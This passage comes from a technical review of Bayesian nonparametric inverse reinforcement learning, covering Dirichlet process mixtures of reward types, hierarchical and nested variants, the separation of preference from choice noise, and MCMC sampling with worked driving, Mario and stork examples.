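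The prior penalized the extra type only slightly. At α = 1, the five-type partition is three quarters as probable under the prior as the correct partition.

Knowing which player produced each trajectory would have ruled this result out. There would have been four players to cluster instead of twelve trajectories, which reduces the possible partitions from about 4.2 million to 15, and no player could have been split between types. Ignoring the effect of the prior, the coin collector would have joined the expert's type only if the stray trajectory favoured the expert's reward by more than the other two together favoured the coin collector's. All three enemy-killer trajectories would also have contributed to one estimate of that player's reward, whereas the reward for type 4 was estimated from a single trajectory.

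Using player identities would not have guaranteed the right number of types, because the model could still have merged players. At α = 1, the prior probability that four players all have different types is only 1 in 24. Player labels would also have hidden any real change in the enemy killer's play. Type 4 penalises coins less than type 3, and the simulated player killed about a third fewer enemies when pursuing type 4. One trajectory is too little to show whether the player really changed aims or just had an unusual game.

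Clustering trajectories without using demonstrators' identities can still provide a rough check on whether each person's preferences are stable. In Choi and Kim's result, 8 of 12 pairs of trajectories from the same player share a type, compared with 3 of 54 pairs from different players. This suggests that the players mostly kept to their styles, and that assigning one type to each player would have suited the data better.

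### Pooling demonstrations from many users

Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, argue for pooling demonstrations across users and ignoring who produced them. A traveller's routes over one week may be too few to analyse alone, and the same person may behave inconsistently, for example because of a short attention span. Their method combines the Chinese restaurant process with expectation-maximisation. It computes the probability that each trajectory belongs to each existing type or to a new one. It then resamples each trajectory's assignment from these probabilities, which removes most of the unlikely new types, and takes one gradient step to improve each type's reward.

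They tested it on two hand-written driving policies, an aggressive driver that cut in front of other cars and an evasive driver that kept away from them. With 25 demonstrations of each in a grid world, the method began with many types but settled on the correct two in fewer than 20 iterations. They then generated another 25 of each in a more realistic driving simulator, where the cars steered as if attracted to their goals and repelled by obstacles. There the method found five types, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 trajectories. The two largest matched the evasive and aggressive styles, but the other ten trajectories matched neither.

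Rajasekaran and colleagues treat this as an advantage. They attribute the odd trajectories to the steering method, and point out that setting them aside keeps them from distorting the two main rewards. That is useful for learning to drive, but a reader who took the count literally would conclude that there were five kinds of driver. Their prior also made it easy for the model to create small types, since α = 3 gives an expected 9.1 types among 50 trajectories. Assigning types to the two simulated drivers instead of their 50 trajectories would have limited the answer to two types, but it would also have forced the ten inconsistent trajectories into the reward estimates.

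Rajasekaran and colleagues also suggest that unexpected types may mean the reward is missing a feature. For example, if evasive drivers behave differently in the rain and the reward has no term for rain, a trajectory model may add another type to account for the difference.

### Groups that share types in different proportions

Demonstrators often come in known groups, such as towns, age bands or employers. An analyst could pool all the towns, which assumes that each has the same mix of types, or fit a separate Dirichlet process to each town. If G0 is continuous, independent processes share no reward functions, so each town gets its own version of the coast lover with a slightly different reward.

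Teh, Jordan and colleagues (2005), in *Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, solve this problem by drawing the base distribution for the towns from a Dirichlet process of its own. For driver i in town g, the model is

G* ~ DP(α, G0)

G_g ~ DP(κ, G*)

r_gi ~ G_g

D_gi ~ P(D | r_gi)

The shared distribution G* is discrete, so it amounts to a list of reward functions with weights w_k. Every town uses the same list with its own weights. The parameter κ controls how closely a town's weights follow the shared ones, just as α controls how closely G follows G0 in an ordinary Dirichlet process. If coast lovers have an overall weight of 0.3, the standard deviation of their share across towns is 0.32 at κ = 1 and 0.10 at κ = 20.

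Teh and colleagues describe the resulting groupings as a Chinese restaurant franchise. Each town is a restaurant and its drivers are the customers. All the restaurants have the same menu, on which each dish is a reward type. Drivers arrive one at a time:

1. In a town with n drivers already seated, the next driver joins a table of m people with probability m/(n + κ), or opens a new table with probability κ/(n + κ).
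2. A new table needs a dish. It gets existing type k with probability M_k/(M + α), where M_k is the number of tables in all towns that have type k and M is the total number of tables. With probability α/(M + α), it gets a new type, with a reward function drawn from G0.
3. Everyone at a table has that table's reward type. Two tables in the same town can have the same type, so the number of tables is not the number of types.

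Suppose κ = α = 1. Ashby has a table of six motorway lovers and a table of three coast lovers. Brill has a table of four coast lovers and a table of one main-road lover. The tenth driver in Ashby joins the motorway table with probability 0.6, joins the coast table with probability 0.3, and opens a new table with probability 0.1. Two of the four existing tables have the coast type, so a new table gets that type with probability 2/5, and the motorway type, the main-road type or a new type with probability 1/5 each. In total, the driver loves the motorway with probability 0.62, the coast with 0.34 and the main road with 0.02, and has a new type with probability 0.02. For the next driver in Brill, the probabilities are 0.03, 0.73, 0.20 and 0.03, in the same order. If Ashby gets its first main-road lover, the model can reuse the reward function it learned in Brill.

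The groups can also be people, with their trajectories as the observations. The likelihood for demonstrator j is then

P(D_j) = Π_i Σ_k π_jk P(D_ji | r_k)

where π_jk is the share of type k in that person's own mix of goals. When κ is close to zero, each person has only one type, which gives the demonstrator likelihood. When κ is very large, everyone has the population's mix, which gives the trajectory likelihood. Teh and colleagues put vague gamma priors on both concentration parameters, so the data can help to decide how consistent people are. Before any data, two trajectories by different people share a type with probability 1/(1 + α), and two by the same person do so with probability

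1/(1 + κ) + κ/[(1 + κ)(1 + α)]

At κ = α = 1, these probabilities are 1/2 and 3/4.

The hierarchical model could have changed the type assigned to the coin collector's stray trajectory in the Mario data. Suppose the other eleven trajectories were assigned to the correct four types. With trajectory labels, the prior odds are 3 to 2 in favour of grouping the stray trajectory with the expert's, because the expert's type has more trajectories. In the hierarchical model with κ = α = 1 and one table per player, the odds are 11 to 1 in favour of the coin collector's type over the expert's. A player's trajectory can still be assigned to another type, but this requires stronger evidence. When identities are known and the analyst is unsure whether preferences are stable, the hierarchical model seems a better default than either of the simpler likelihoods.

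Clustering trajectories requires each trajectory to be informative on its own. Ten single trips by a driver who alternates between loving the motorway and loving the coast look the same as ten trips by a driver who is indifferent between them.

Researchers have used the hierarchical Dirichlet process in inverse reinforcement learning to model an agent that switches between rewards over time. Nobody appears to have used it to share reward types across groups of demonstrators.

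### Clustering whole groups

An analyst may instead want to know which towns are alike. A hierarchical Dirichlet process gives each town its own proportions but does not sort the towns into clusters. A nested Dirichlet process does. In the notation used above, the version in *Nested stochastic block model for simultaneously clustering networks and nodes* (2023) is

Q ~ DP(α, DP(κ, G0))

G_g ~ Q

r_gi ~ G_g

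D_gi ~ P(D | r_gi)

Each atom of Q is a distribution over reward functions, such as "70% motorway lovers and 30% coast lovers", rather than a single reward function as in an ordinary Dirichlet process. The model draws one of these profiles for each town and then draws a reward function for each driver from the town's profile. Towns with the same profile form a cluster and share both reward types and proportions. *Bayesian Nonparametric Multilevel Clustering with Group-Level Contexts* (2014) gives the prior probability that two groups fall into the same cluster as 1/(α + 1).

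If G0 is continuous, towns in different clusters share no atoms, because each profile's atoms are drawn independently from G0. *Nested Atoms Model with Application to Clustering Big Population-Scale Single-Cell Data* (2026) cites a proof by Camerlenghi and colleagues that two groups with an atom in common must belong to the same cluster. *Advances in Bayesian random partition models* (2023) adds that all nested processes have this property.

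This is a serious problem for reward types. Suppose that 80% of drivers in Ashby and 20% of drivers in Brill love the motorway, and everyone else loves the coast. The nested model can put both towns in one cluster and lose the difference in proportions, or it can separate them and fit a motorway type and a coast type for each town, in which case the analyst would report four reward types instead of two.

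Making the inner base distribution discrete, as in the hierarchical model, solves this problem. Replacing G0 in the first line with G* ~ DP(η, G0), where η is another concentration parameter, lets different profiles reuse the same rewards in different proportions. *Bayesian Nonparametric Multilevel Clustering with Group-Level Contexts* makes this change. *Flexible clustering via hidden hierarchical Dirichlet priors* (Lijoi, Prünster and Rebaudo, 2022) also combines two discrete structures to avoid the problem, and derives an exact formula for the probability of the resulting partitions. Another option, the latent nested process, allows some shared types but requires them to have the same weights in every group, which wouldn't fit Ashby and Brill.

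Nested models can also cluster people by their mix of goals. *Functional Clustering in Nested Designs*, by Rodriguez and Dunson, treats a similar problem in which each subject supplies several curves. It groups subjects by the whole distribution of their curves, whereas standard methods group them by their average curve. Applied to drivers, this approach could separate someone who wants speed on weekdays and scenery at weekends from someone who always wants a little of both, if each trajectory contained enough choices to identify its reward. There seem to be no published applications of nested Dirichlet processes to reward functions.

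### Letting age or context change the proportions

Some differences between demonstrators are continuous. Dividing drivers into age bands would discard information within each band, and a model with unrelated bands would ignore the likely similarity between drivers of 39 and 41. A dependent Dirichlet process, which Steven MacEachern introduced in 1999, has a different distribution over rewards for each value x of a covariate such as age. Quintana, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *The Dependent Dirichlet Process and Related Models*, write it in stick-breaking form. For reward functions, it becomes

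G_x = Σ_k w_k(x) δ[r_k(x)]

where δ[r] puts all its probability on the reward function r, and the weights follow the usual stick-breaking rule with fractions v_k(x) that depend on x. At any one age, G_x is an ordinary Dirichlet process. To connect the ages, MacEachern draws a smooth random curve over x from a Gaussian process for each v_k, and then rescales its height at every x so that the result follows a Beta distribution. The distribution of rewards therefore changes gradually with age. The hierarchical Dirichlet process is a special case, as Teh and colleagues point out, in which x is the name of a group and the weights depend on the group.

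The general version lets both the weights and the reward functions depend on x, but most applications fix one of them. Quintana and colleagues report that the most popular version fixes the weights, mainly because samplers for ordinary Dirichlet processes then still work. For reward types, this would mean that the same share of people love the coast at every age, but how much they love it changes. An analyst who wants to know whether older drivers are more likely to be coast lovers needs fixed rewards and weights that vary with age:

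G_x = Σ_k w_k(x) δ[r_k]

Suppose that v_1, the fraction of the stick that goes to the motorway type, is 0.7 at age 25 and 0.3 at age 65, while v_2, the fraction of the remainder that goes to the coast type, is 0.5 at both ages. The weights of the motorway and coast types are then 0.70 and 0.15 at 25, and 0.30 and 0.35 at 65. If we consider only these two types and β = 1, the probability that someone is the coast type after one trip by the coast is 61% at 25 and 90% at 65. After the ten trips in the earlier example, it is above 99.8% at either age. Covariates therefore help most when we have observed little of each person's behaviour, which is also when a wrong assumption about the effect of age would do the most damage.

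The covariate can also describe the situation instead of the person. If a driver's type depends on the weather, for example, x belongs to the trajectory, and giving each driver a single label would be wrong. Rajasekaran and colleagues mention what may be the closest example in reward learning, an extension of Choi and Kim's model that infers driving behaviour on roads that differ in width, number of lanes and whether they are one-way or two-way.

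## Separating different preferences from different amounts of error

The examples so far mostly use the same β for every driver, but some people choose the road they prefer much more consistently than others. A model that uses one β for everyone can infer several reward types among people who all want the same thing.

### How unequal noise becomes extra types

The trouble starts with the scale of the reward. Suppose that Q solves the Bellman equation for a reward R. If we multiply R by a positive number c, then cQ solves the equation for the new reward:

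cR(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max cQ(s′, a′) = cQ(s, a)

Choice probabilities depend only on the product βQ. A person with reward cR and rationality β therefore behaves exactly like a person with reward R and rationality cβ.

With a single demonstrator, the analyst can set the precision β to 1 and let the scale of the reward capture how consistent the demonstrator is. In a mixture, everyone of the same type shares one reward, so a fixed β also forces them to be equally consistent. Zhu and colleagues point out that Choi and Kim's model uses one fixed β for everybody. The model's normal prior on the reward weights lets the size of the reward vary, so the model can fit noisier people by assigning them to a separate type with smaller rewards.

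Suppose that 100 drivers all have the reward (2, 0, 0), but half have β = 1 and half have β = 0.5. The drivers with β = 1 take the motorway on 79% of trips and the others on 58%, since e/(e + 2) is about 0.58. A model with β fixed at 1 can match the 58% only with a reward of (1, 0, 0). Under a Dirichlet process prior with α = 1, dividing the drivers into these two groups lowers the log prior probability by 70 nats compared with one type for everybody. A single type would fit the average share of 68%. Fitting the two groups separately raises the log likelihood by about 0.026 nats per trip, or 2.6 nats each time all 100 drivers make a trip. After about 27 trips each, this gain exceeds the prior penalty and the model favours two reward types. More trips strengthen this result, because the groups do behave differently even though they have the same reward.

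### Comparing rewards on a common scale

An analyst can check for such types by normalising the rewards. In the route example, this means subtracting each reward vector's mean and dividing the result by its length. Both (2, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) become (0.82, −0.41, −0.41), while the coast lover's (0, 0, 2) becomes (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82). Types that match after normalisation differ only in scale, so the analyst should report them as one preference with two levels of noise. Estimated rewards will never match exactly, so the comparison has to allow for their posterior uncertainty.

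In the Mario experiment, for example, noise alone can't explain why the enemy killer's games fell into two types. In one type, the penalty for a coin was as large as the reward for a kill, and in the other it was only 0.42 times as large. A difference in noise would not change this ratio.

Normalisation is partly a convention. Caring half as much about the motorway has the same effect on someone's choices as being twice as noisy, so choices alone can't show which one explains a difference between two people. Normalising attributes the whole difference to noise.

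When a problem has several states, rewards can also differ by shaping. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and a reward function charges a driver 0.9 for reaching a petrol station, then pays 1 for whatever the driver does next. After discounting, the charge and the payment cancel, so adding them changes no choice. More generally, we can pick any number h(s) for each state and replace R with

R̃(s, a) = R(s, a) − h(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′)

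Shaping lowers every Q in a state by the same amount, h(s), and leaves the policy unchanged. Unlike unequal noise, it doesn't create extra types, because the shaped and unshaped rewards explain any record equally well. But it can make two rewards for the same behaviour look different, so the check above can miss a duplicate.

Zhu and colleagues remove both ambiguities. They choose h so that R̃ averages zero over the actions in every state, by solving a set of linear equations that has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. They then divide both R̃ and the temperature by the root-mean-square size of R̃. They prove that each policy then corresponds to exactly one reward and one temperature, except when a demonstrator chooses uniformly at random in every state, because that demonstrator's centred reward is zero and has no direction to compare with others'.

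### Estimating rewards and temperatures together

TRAIL-IRL, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, fits K normalised rewards and H temperatures (values of 1/β, written λ). Any reward can occur with any temperature, so the probability of trajectory i is

P(D_i) = Σ_k Σ_h w_kh Π P(a | s, r_k, λ_h)

where w_kh is the share of trajectories with reward k and temperature h. Two people with the same preference can therefore differ in consistency without needing separate rewards. The choice rule is again a softmax, but planning now allows for the demonstrator's own future randomness. In the Bellman equation, λ log Σ exp(Q/λ) replaces the maximum of Q.

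This is a finite mixture rather than a Dirichlet process mixture. Zhu and colleagues fit it with a version of expectation-maximisation from many starting points. They choose the K and H with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is −2 times the log likelihood plus log n for each free parameter.

They also prove that the distribution of trajectories determines the rewards, temperatures and weights if each trajectory has at least 2KH|S| − 1 actions, where |S| is the number of states. The analyst must know the transition probabilities, every state must be reachable from every other, the rewards and the temperatures must all be distinct, and every combination of reward and temperature must have positive weight. The proof uses the fact that the action frequencies in a long trajectory settle to values that determine its policy, which determines a single normalised reward and temperature.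 For two rewards and two temperatures in the route problem, which has one state, seven trips per driver are enough, although learning the distribution exactly would still take infinitely many drivers.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that a model with KH normalised rewards and a single shared temperature can never exactly reproduce a mixture of K rewards and H ≥ 2 temperatures, given trajectories of the same minimum length. In their three-action example, some demonstrators take their favourite action 98% of the time and others only 40%. If the shared temperature is low enough to match the mixture's share of demonstrators who take the first action three times in a row, the model produces too few who take each action once.

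This result depends on normalisation. If rewards can have any size, four rewards with a common temperature of 1 can exactly reproduce the behaviour of two rewards, each at two temperatures. In the route example, the four rewards would be (2, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 1). Choi and Kim's model leaves the size of the reward free, so the theorem does not guarantee that the model will separate differences in noise from differences in preference.

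### Simulated trajectories with two sources of variation

Zhu and colleagues simulated movement on an 8 × 10 grid with rewards for approaching different corners. With two rewards, two temperatures and 300 trajectories, the adjusted Rand index for the four combinations was 0.34 when trajectories had 10 actions, 0.56 with 100 and 0.97 with 1,000. Adding trajectories did not make up for short ones. Going from 50 to 300 trajectories of 10 actions more than halved the error in the estimated rewards, but raised the index only from 0.32 to 0.34. Temperatures close together are also hard to separate. With four temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5, the index was 0.46 even with 1,000 actions per trajectory.

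They then fitted a model with four normalised rewards and a single shared temperature to data generated from two rewards and two temperatures. Its index was 0.50, compared with 0.97 for the crossed model. Sorting perfectly by reward while ignoring temperature would also score about 0.50, so this model probably recovered the preferences and missed only the differences in noise.

The appendix supports this reading. For the same kind of data, common-temperature models with two, three and four rewards had median BICs 1,363, 1,386 and 1,409 points worse than the true model. Each additional reward raised the BIC by 22.8, exactly the penalty for its four extra parameters, so it did not improve the fit. For data from three rewards and two temperatures, a fourth reward improved the fit slightly, but not enough to justify its parameters. Ignoring differences in temperature made the models fit badly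 but did not add reward types, because a normalised reward can't be a scaled-down copy of another.

When Zhu and colleagues used BIC to select the number of rewards and the number of temperatures, they recovered the correct pair in 90% to 100% of simulations, depending on the setting. Every mistake was one reward or one temperature too many. The simulations used trajectories of 1,000 actions and a correctly specified choice model, conditions that few real data sets meet.

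### Migrating storks

For the white storks mentioned earlier, Zhu and colleagues divided the autumn migration corridor into 7,893 cells, each 20 km wide. A bird's daily action was to stay in its cell or to move in one of eight directions. The reward depended on the bird's expected position the next day and on whether it stayed. The table gives the BIC of each model relative to the best one:

| Number of rewards | One temperature | Two | Three | Four |
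|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 710.7 | 281.3 | 220.2 | 178.2 |
| 2 | 290.8 | 82.4 | 43.7 | 42.8 |
| 3 | 179.1 | 32.3 | 1.8 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 198.2 | 24.7 | 0.0 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 204.0 | 47.4 | 24.8 | 5.7 |

The evidence for different temperatures is overwhelming, but allowing for them did not reduce the number of rewards. The best model with a common temperature has three rewards, while the best overall has four rewards and three temperatures. With four temperatures, the best number of rewards is five. All these models use normalised rewards, which left little scope for noise to appear as extra types in the common-temperature models. Testing for that effect would require a model with unnormalised rewards.

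The choice between three and four rewards is also close. With three temperatures, the difference in BIC is only 1.75, which corresponds to odds of about 2.4 to 1. Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, warn that BIC tends to choose many components on real data, which is another reason not to rely on the fourth. The identifiability theorem doesn't settle the choice, because for four rewards and three temperatures its guarantee applies only to trajectories of about 189,000 daily moves, and the birds averaged 74. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so shorter records may still be informative.

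Two of the four rewards favour flying southwest, one of them with more stops. The third favours staying in the north, and the fourth going farther south. Younger birds were more likely to have the direct southwestward reward, and older birds the northern one. The northern class has birds at all three temperatures, which is consistent with one preference and different amounts of noise. The class that went farthest south contains only six bird-years, all at the highest temperature, so the data give little evidence about whether that reward also occurs with less noise.

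Temperature measures everything that the reward leaves out, as well as error, so a high temperature may not mean that a bird made mistakes. Birds with higher temperatures, and so less regular paths, tended to be farther ahead on the route than others in their class. A temperature higher by 0.5, about the gap between the lowest and highest levels, was associated with a position score 0.25 higher on a scale from 0 for always last to 1 for always first (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.43). Zhu and colleagues suggest that birds in front search for rising air and that others follow them. The reward contains no term for air currents, so purposeful searching would look like randomness.

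### A separate noise level for each person

If the analyst knows who produced each trajectory, each demonstrator can have their own β. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) takes this approach but assumes that all demonstrators share one true reward, with weights θ. Demonstrator i acts with precision β_i on a distorted version of these weights, θ + ε_i. The method estimates θ and every ε_i and β_i together, and demonstrators with a higher β_i have more influence on the estimate of θ.

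The choices depend only on the product β_i(θ + ε_i), so different values of θ can fit equally well, as Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge. Suppose Anna acts on the reward (2, 0, 0) and Ben on (0, 0, 2), both with β = 1. The shared reward could be (1, 0, 1), with each of them overrating one road and underrating another. It could also be (2, 0, 0), with Anna right and Ben badly mistaken. Or there may be no shared reward, and they want different things. Their choices are the same in all three cases, so the analyst has to decide whether to treat systematic differences as preferences or as errors.

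An analyst looking for reward types could keep the individual β_i and drop the individual distortions. Each type would have a normalised reward r_k, and the probability of person i's record would be

P(D_i | type k) = ∫ Π P(a | s, r_k, β) p(β) dβ

where p(β) describes how consistency varies in the population. This model could put all 100 motorway lovers in one type, however many trips they made. With the original Bellman equation, it would need no extra planning, because Q does not depend on β. With the version in TRAIL-IRL, every new temperature requires solving the decision problem again.

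Noisy choices reveal little about what people want. Halving a coast lover's β from 1 to 0.5 cuts the average evidence per trip from 1.36 nats to 0.36, even if the analyst knows β. The five coast lovers among 100 drivers, who needed about three trips each to stand out, would now need about eleven. People with a β near zero will mostly join the largest type, because the prior favours it and their choices provide almost no evidence against it. The size of that type may then reflect noise more than the number of people who share its preference.

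### When the choice model itself is wrong

Individual noise levels do not make the softmax rule exactly right, since people also follow habits and respond to events that nobody recorded. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, prove that even a very small error in the assumed form of the components can ruin the count in large samples. They consider finite mixtures with a prior on the number of components. If no finite mixture of the assumed components exactly matches the distribution of the data, the posterior probability of every particular number of components goes to zero as observations accumulate. The theorem requires four conditions:

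- The prior gives positive probability to mixtures arbitrarily close to the true distribution, in terms of Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- A small change in a component's parameters makes only a small change in its distribution.
- Different finite sets of components and weights always produce different distributions.
- As parameters become extreme, components either spread out indefinitely or collapse into spikes.

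The proof first shows that, with enough data, the posterior concentrates on distributions very close to the true one. It then shows that mixtures with at most k components can't get arbitrarily close to the true distribution. If they could, their parameters would have to approach some limit, since flat or spiked components can't help to match it. That limit would be an exact match with at most k components, which contradicts the assumption that no finite mixture matches. The posterior probability of each k therefore goes to zero as the data grow.

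Cai and colleagues also observed this when they fitted normal components to samples of 50 to 10,000 points from one or two Laplace distributions, which have sharper peaks and heavier tails than normal distributions. The estimated number of components kept growing as the samples got larger, even when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution and the rest came from two normal ones. In gene-expression data from mouse brain cells, the estimate matched the accepted number of cell types with 100 cells but exceeded it with larger samples. Capping the number of components does not solve the problem, because the posterior then usually concentrates on the maximum.

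The theorem does not apply directly to reward types. If each driver chooses among three roads on each of ten trips, only 66 combinations of counts are possible. Any mixture of more than 66 different policies can then be reweighted without changing its predictions for these records, which violates the third condition. The number of inferred types need not grow without limit in such data, but extra types can still reduce the misfit. Cai and colleagues conjecture that the theorem also holds for Dirichlet process mixtures, which can overcount for a separate reason even when the components are correct.

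In *On Misspecified Error Distributions in Bayesian Functional Clustering*, Iwashige, Wakayama and colleagues (2025) study a Dirichlet process mixture that clusters curves rather than rewards. Many such models assume that the measurement errors at different points on a curve are independent. Iwashige and colleagues prove that when the errors are correlated, this assumption makes the model much too likely to put a curve in a new cluster. Under their conditions, the ratio of this probability to the probability under a model with the correct errors grows without limit as the number of points on each curve increases. This can happen even when the number of curves stays fixed. If the assumed correlations are close enough to the true ones, the ratio tends to one.

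Trajectories carry a similar risk, because the likelihood treats each choice as separate evidence. Suppose roadworks that the analyst doesn't know about send a motorway lover along the coast five mornings in a row. At β = 1, the five trips favour the coast reward by 10 nats, or about 22,000 to 1, although they reflect a single event. Iwashige and colleagues argue that a better error model can prevent extra clusters more effectively than a prior that discourages them. For reward types, that might mean allowing for habits or recording the roadworks.

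### Making the model more tolerant

Another option is to make each type's component more flexible, for example by letting members' rewards vary slightly around a shared centre. It is hard to decide how much variation to allow. The model still splits types to account for small differences if it allows too little, but with too much, one type can cover both motorway and coast lovers, as in Beliaev and Pedarsani's model, which treats their differences as distortions. Cai and colleagues add that more complex components still lead to divergence unless their form is exactly right.

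Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, keep the simple components and change how the analyst uses the data. Their coarsened posterior assumes only that the model produced data close to the observed data, whereas the usual posterior assumes it produced exactly those data. If closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence and the tolerance has an exponential prior with mean 1/c, the result is roughly the usual posterior with the likelihood raised to the power c/(c + n), where n is the number of observations. The data therefore never count for more than c observations, however large n becomes. For example, to ignore a bias of about 0.02 in the probability of heads when testing whether a coin is fair, the analyst would set c to 1,250.

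Miller and Dunson fitted normal components to data from two skewed distributions. Under the usual posterior, the number of components kept increasing as the sample grew, while under the coarsened posterior it settled at two. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) combines two remedies, skewed components and a coarsened posterior, to sort blood cells.

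Coarsening also weakens the evidence for types that are real. With 100 drivers and c = 100, the power is one half, so the five coast lovers would need about six trips each instead of three. The spurious division between consistent and inconsistent motorway lovers would appear after about 54 trips each instead of 27. Coarsening would delay this division but not prevent it, because the power depends on the number of drivers and does not fall as each driver's record gets longer.

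One tolerance may not suit every type, even as the sample grows. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) describes a simulation with two skewed clusters. Coarsening worked well when both were equally skewed, but when one was more skewed, it split the more skewed cluster into several. It could likewise split one reward type into several if people of that type depart further from the softmax rule than people of another.

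Zhu and colleagues measure how unequal noise affects reward classes in finite mixtures with normalised rewards, and Iwashige and colleagues measure overcounting in Dirichlet process mixtures of curves. Neither study shows how often a Dirichlet process mixture of rewards splits a single preference into several types. A simulation could test this directly by generating demonstrators who share one reward but differ in β, then comparing the number of types found under a fixed β with the number found when each demonstrator has a separate β, as the records get longer.

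## Sampling the posterior when every likelihood needs planning

The calculations so far have compared a few groupings at a time. The full posterior covers every possible grouping, and there are about 5 × 10¹¹⁵ ways to divide 100 drivers into types, so analysts use Markov chain Monte Carlo. They start with a grouping and a reward function for each type, then make a long series of random changes. The rules for these changes ensure that, in the long run, the chain visits each combination of grouping and rewards in proportion to its posterior probability. If 30% of the chain's steps have three types, the estimated posterior probability of three types is 30%.

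With reward functions, the main obstacle is the cost of planning, since a long run may consider hundreds of thousands of candidate rewards.

### Why simple Gibbs sampling fails

Gibbs sampling updates one unknown at a time, drawing it from its distribution given the data and all the other unknowns. To update driver i's type, we remove the driver and treat them as the last to arrive, which exchangeability allows. The probabilities are then

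P(join type k) ∝ n_k × P(D_i | r_k)

P(open a new type) ∝ α × ∫ P(D_i | r) dG0(r)

where n_k is the number of other drivers in type k. The integral is the probability of the driver's record averaged over all the rewards that a new type might have. It has a simple formula when G0 is conjugate to the likelihood, meaning that the posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior. Normal data with a normal prior on their mean are an example. Softmax choices with normally distributed rewards are not, and in a problem with many states, evaluating the integrand at a single reward already requires planning.

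Suppose a driver takes the motorway seven times, the main road twice and the coast road once. Of nine other drivers, six belong to a motorway type with reward (2, 0, 0) and three to a coast type with reward (0, 0, 2), and α = β = 1. The driver's record has probability 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ under the motorway reward and 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ under the coast reward. If G0 gives each road an independent standard normal reward, numerical integration gives 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ for a new type. We multiply these probabilities by the type sizes, 6 and 3, and by α = 1 for the new type, then rescale them to sum to one. The driver has a 96.6% chance of joining the motorway type, a 3.4% chance of opening a new type, and almost no chance of joining the coast type.

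This integral is easy because only two differences between rewards matter. Choi and Kim's grid problem has 16 reward weights, far too many to integrate over with a numerical grid.

Estimating the probability of a new type by averaging the likelihood over a few draws from G0 makes the chain converge to the wrong distribution, however long it runs. Neal (2000) explains why in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*. The parameters that suit one observation often occupy a small part of G0, so a few draws may all miss them, which makes the estimated probability much too low. If the chain does open a new type with a suitable parameter, the next update discards that parameter and makes fresh draws. These will probably miss, and the new type then disappears.

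### Neal's Algorithms 5 and 8

Neal's Algorithm 5 avoids the integral by proposing a change and then deciding whether to accept it. It does the following for each driver, once or several times per sweep through the data:

1. Propose a type from the prior, using the Chinese restaurant process with this driver as the last to arrive.
2. If the proposed type is new, draw its reward from G0.
3. Accept the proposal with probability min{1, P(D_i | proposed reward) / P(D_i | current reward)}. Otherwise, leave the driver where they were.

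After updating the labels, the sampler updates each type's reward given its members' records. The Metropolis–Hastings acceptance rule multiplies the ratio of posterior probabilities by the ratio of the reverse and forward proposal probabilities. Because the proposals come from the prior, the prior terms cancel and only the likelihoods remain.

Algorithm 8 compares all the options at once:

1. Draw m candidate rewards from G0 for possible new types. If the driver is currently the only member of a type, use that type's reward in place of the first draw.
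2. Choose existing type k with probability proportional to n_k × P(D_i | r_k), or one of the candidates with probability proportional to (α/m) × P(D_i | candidate).
3. Discard any reward that no driver is using.

Keeping a lone driver's current reward among the candidates fixes the flaw in the shortcut. Neal shows that the chain then has exactly the right long-run distribution for any m, even m = 1, where the chance of opening a new type varies widely from draw to draw. For the driver in the example, a single candidate of (1, 0, 0) would give a 13% chance of opening a new type, while a candidate of (0, 0, 1) would give a 0.04% chance.

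Neal compared the algorithms on nine data points, using normal components and α = 1. The autocorrelation time in the table is the number of sweeps that provide as much information about the number of components as one independent draw from the posterior. Multiplying it by the time per sweep gives the computing time needed to get that much information.

| Method | Microseconds per sweep | Autocorrelation time | Microseconds per independent draw |
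|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 5, four proposals per observation | 8.6 | 8.1 | 70 |
| Algorithm 8, m = 1 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 41 |
| Algorithm 8, m = 2 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 33 |
| Algorithm 8, m = 30 | 38.0 | 2.0 | 76 |

Algorithm 8 with two candidates was the most efficient in this test, where a new candidate required almost no computation. But with reward functions, every new candidate requires planning.

### Choi and Kim's sampler

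Choi and Kim use Algorithm 5 for the labels, with one proposal per trajectory in each sweep. Suppose the driver in the example is wrongly assigned to the coast type at first. The sampler proposes the motorway type with probability 0.6 and always accepts it, since the record is about 163,000 times as probable under the motorway reward. With probability 0.3 it proposes the coast type and nothing changes. With probability 0.1 it proposes a new type, which it will usually accept because the record is more probable under most rewards than under the coast reward.

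Once the driver is in the motorway type, the sampler accepts about six in a million proposals to return the driver to the coast type. It accepts between 14% and 21% of proposed new types, so at most about 2% of label updates give the driver a separate type.

The second half of each sweep updates the rewards. For type k, let f(r) be the prior density of reward r multiplied by the likelihood of all the trajectories in the type. Choi and Kim propose

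r* = r_k + (τ²/2) ∇log f(r_k) + τε

where ε is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and τ sets the step size. The gradient ∇log f points towards rewards that fit better, so the proposal tends to move uphill, while the noise allows it to explore. This is called a Langevin proposal. The sampler accepts r* with probability

min{1, f(r*) g(r*, r_k) / [f(r_k) g(r_k, r*)]}

where g(x, y) is the density for proposing y from x:

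g(x, y) = (2πτ²)^(−D/2) × exp(−‖y − x − (τ²/2) ∇log f(x)‖² / (2τ²))

Here D is the number of reward weights. (Choi and Kim print x − y instead of y − x, apparently by mistake.) The factor g corrects for uphill proposals being more likely than downhill ones. Without it, the chain would spend too much time near the best-fitting rewards and understate the uncertainty.

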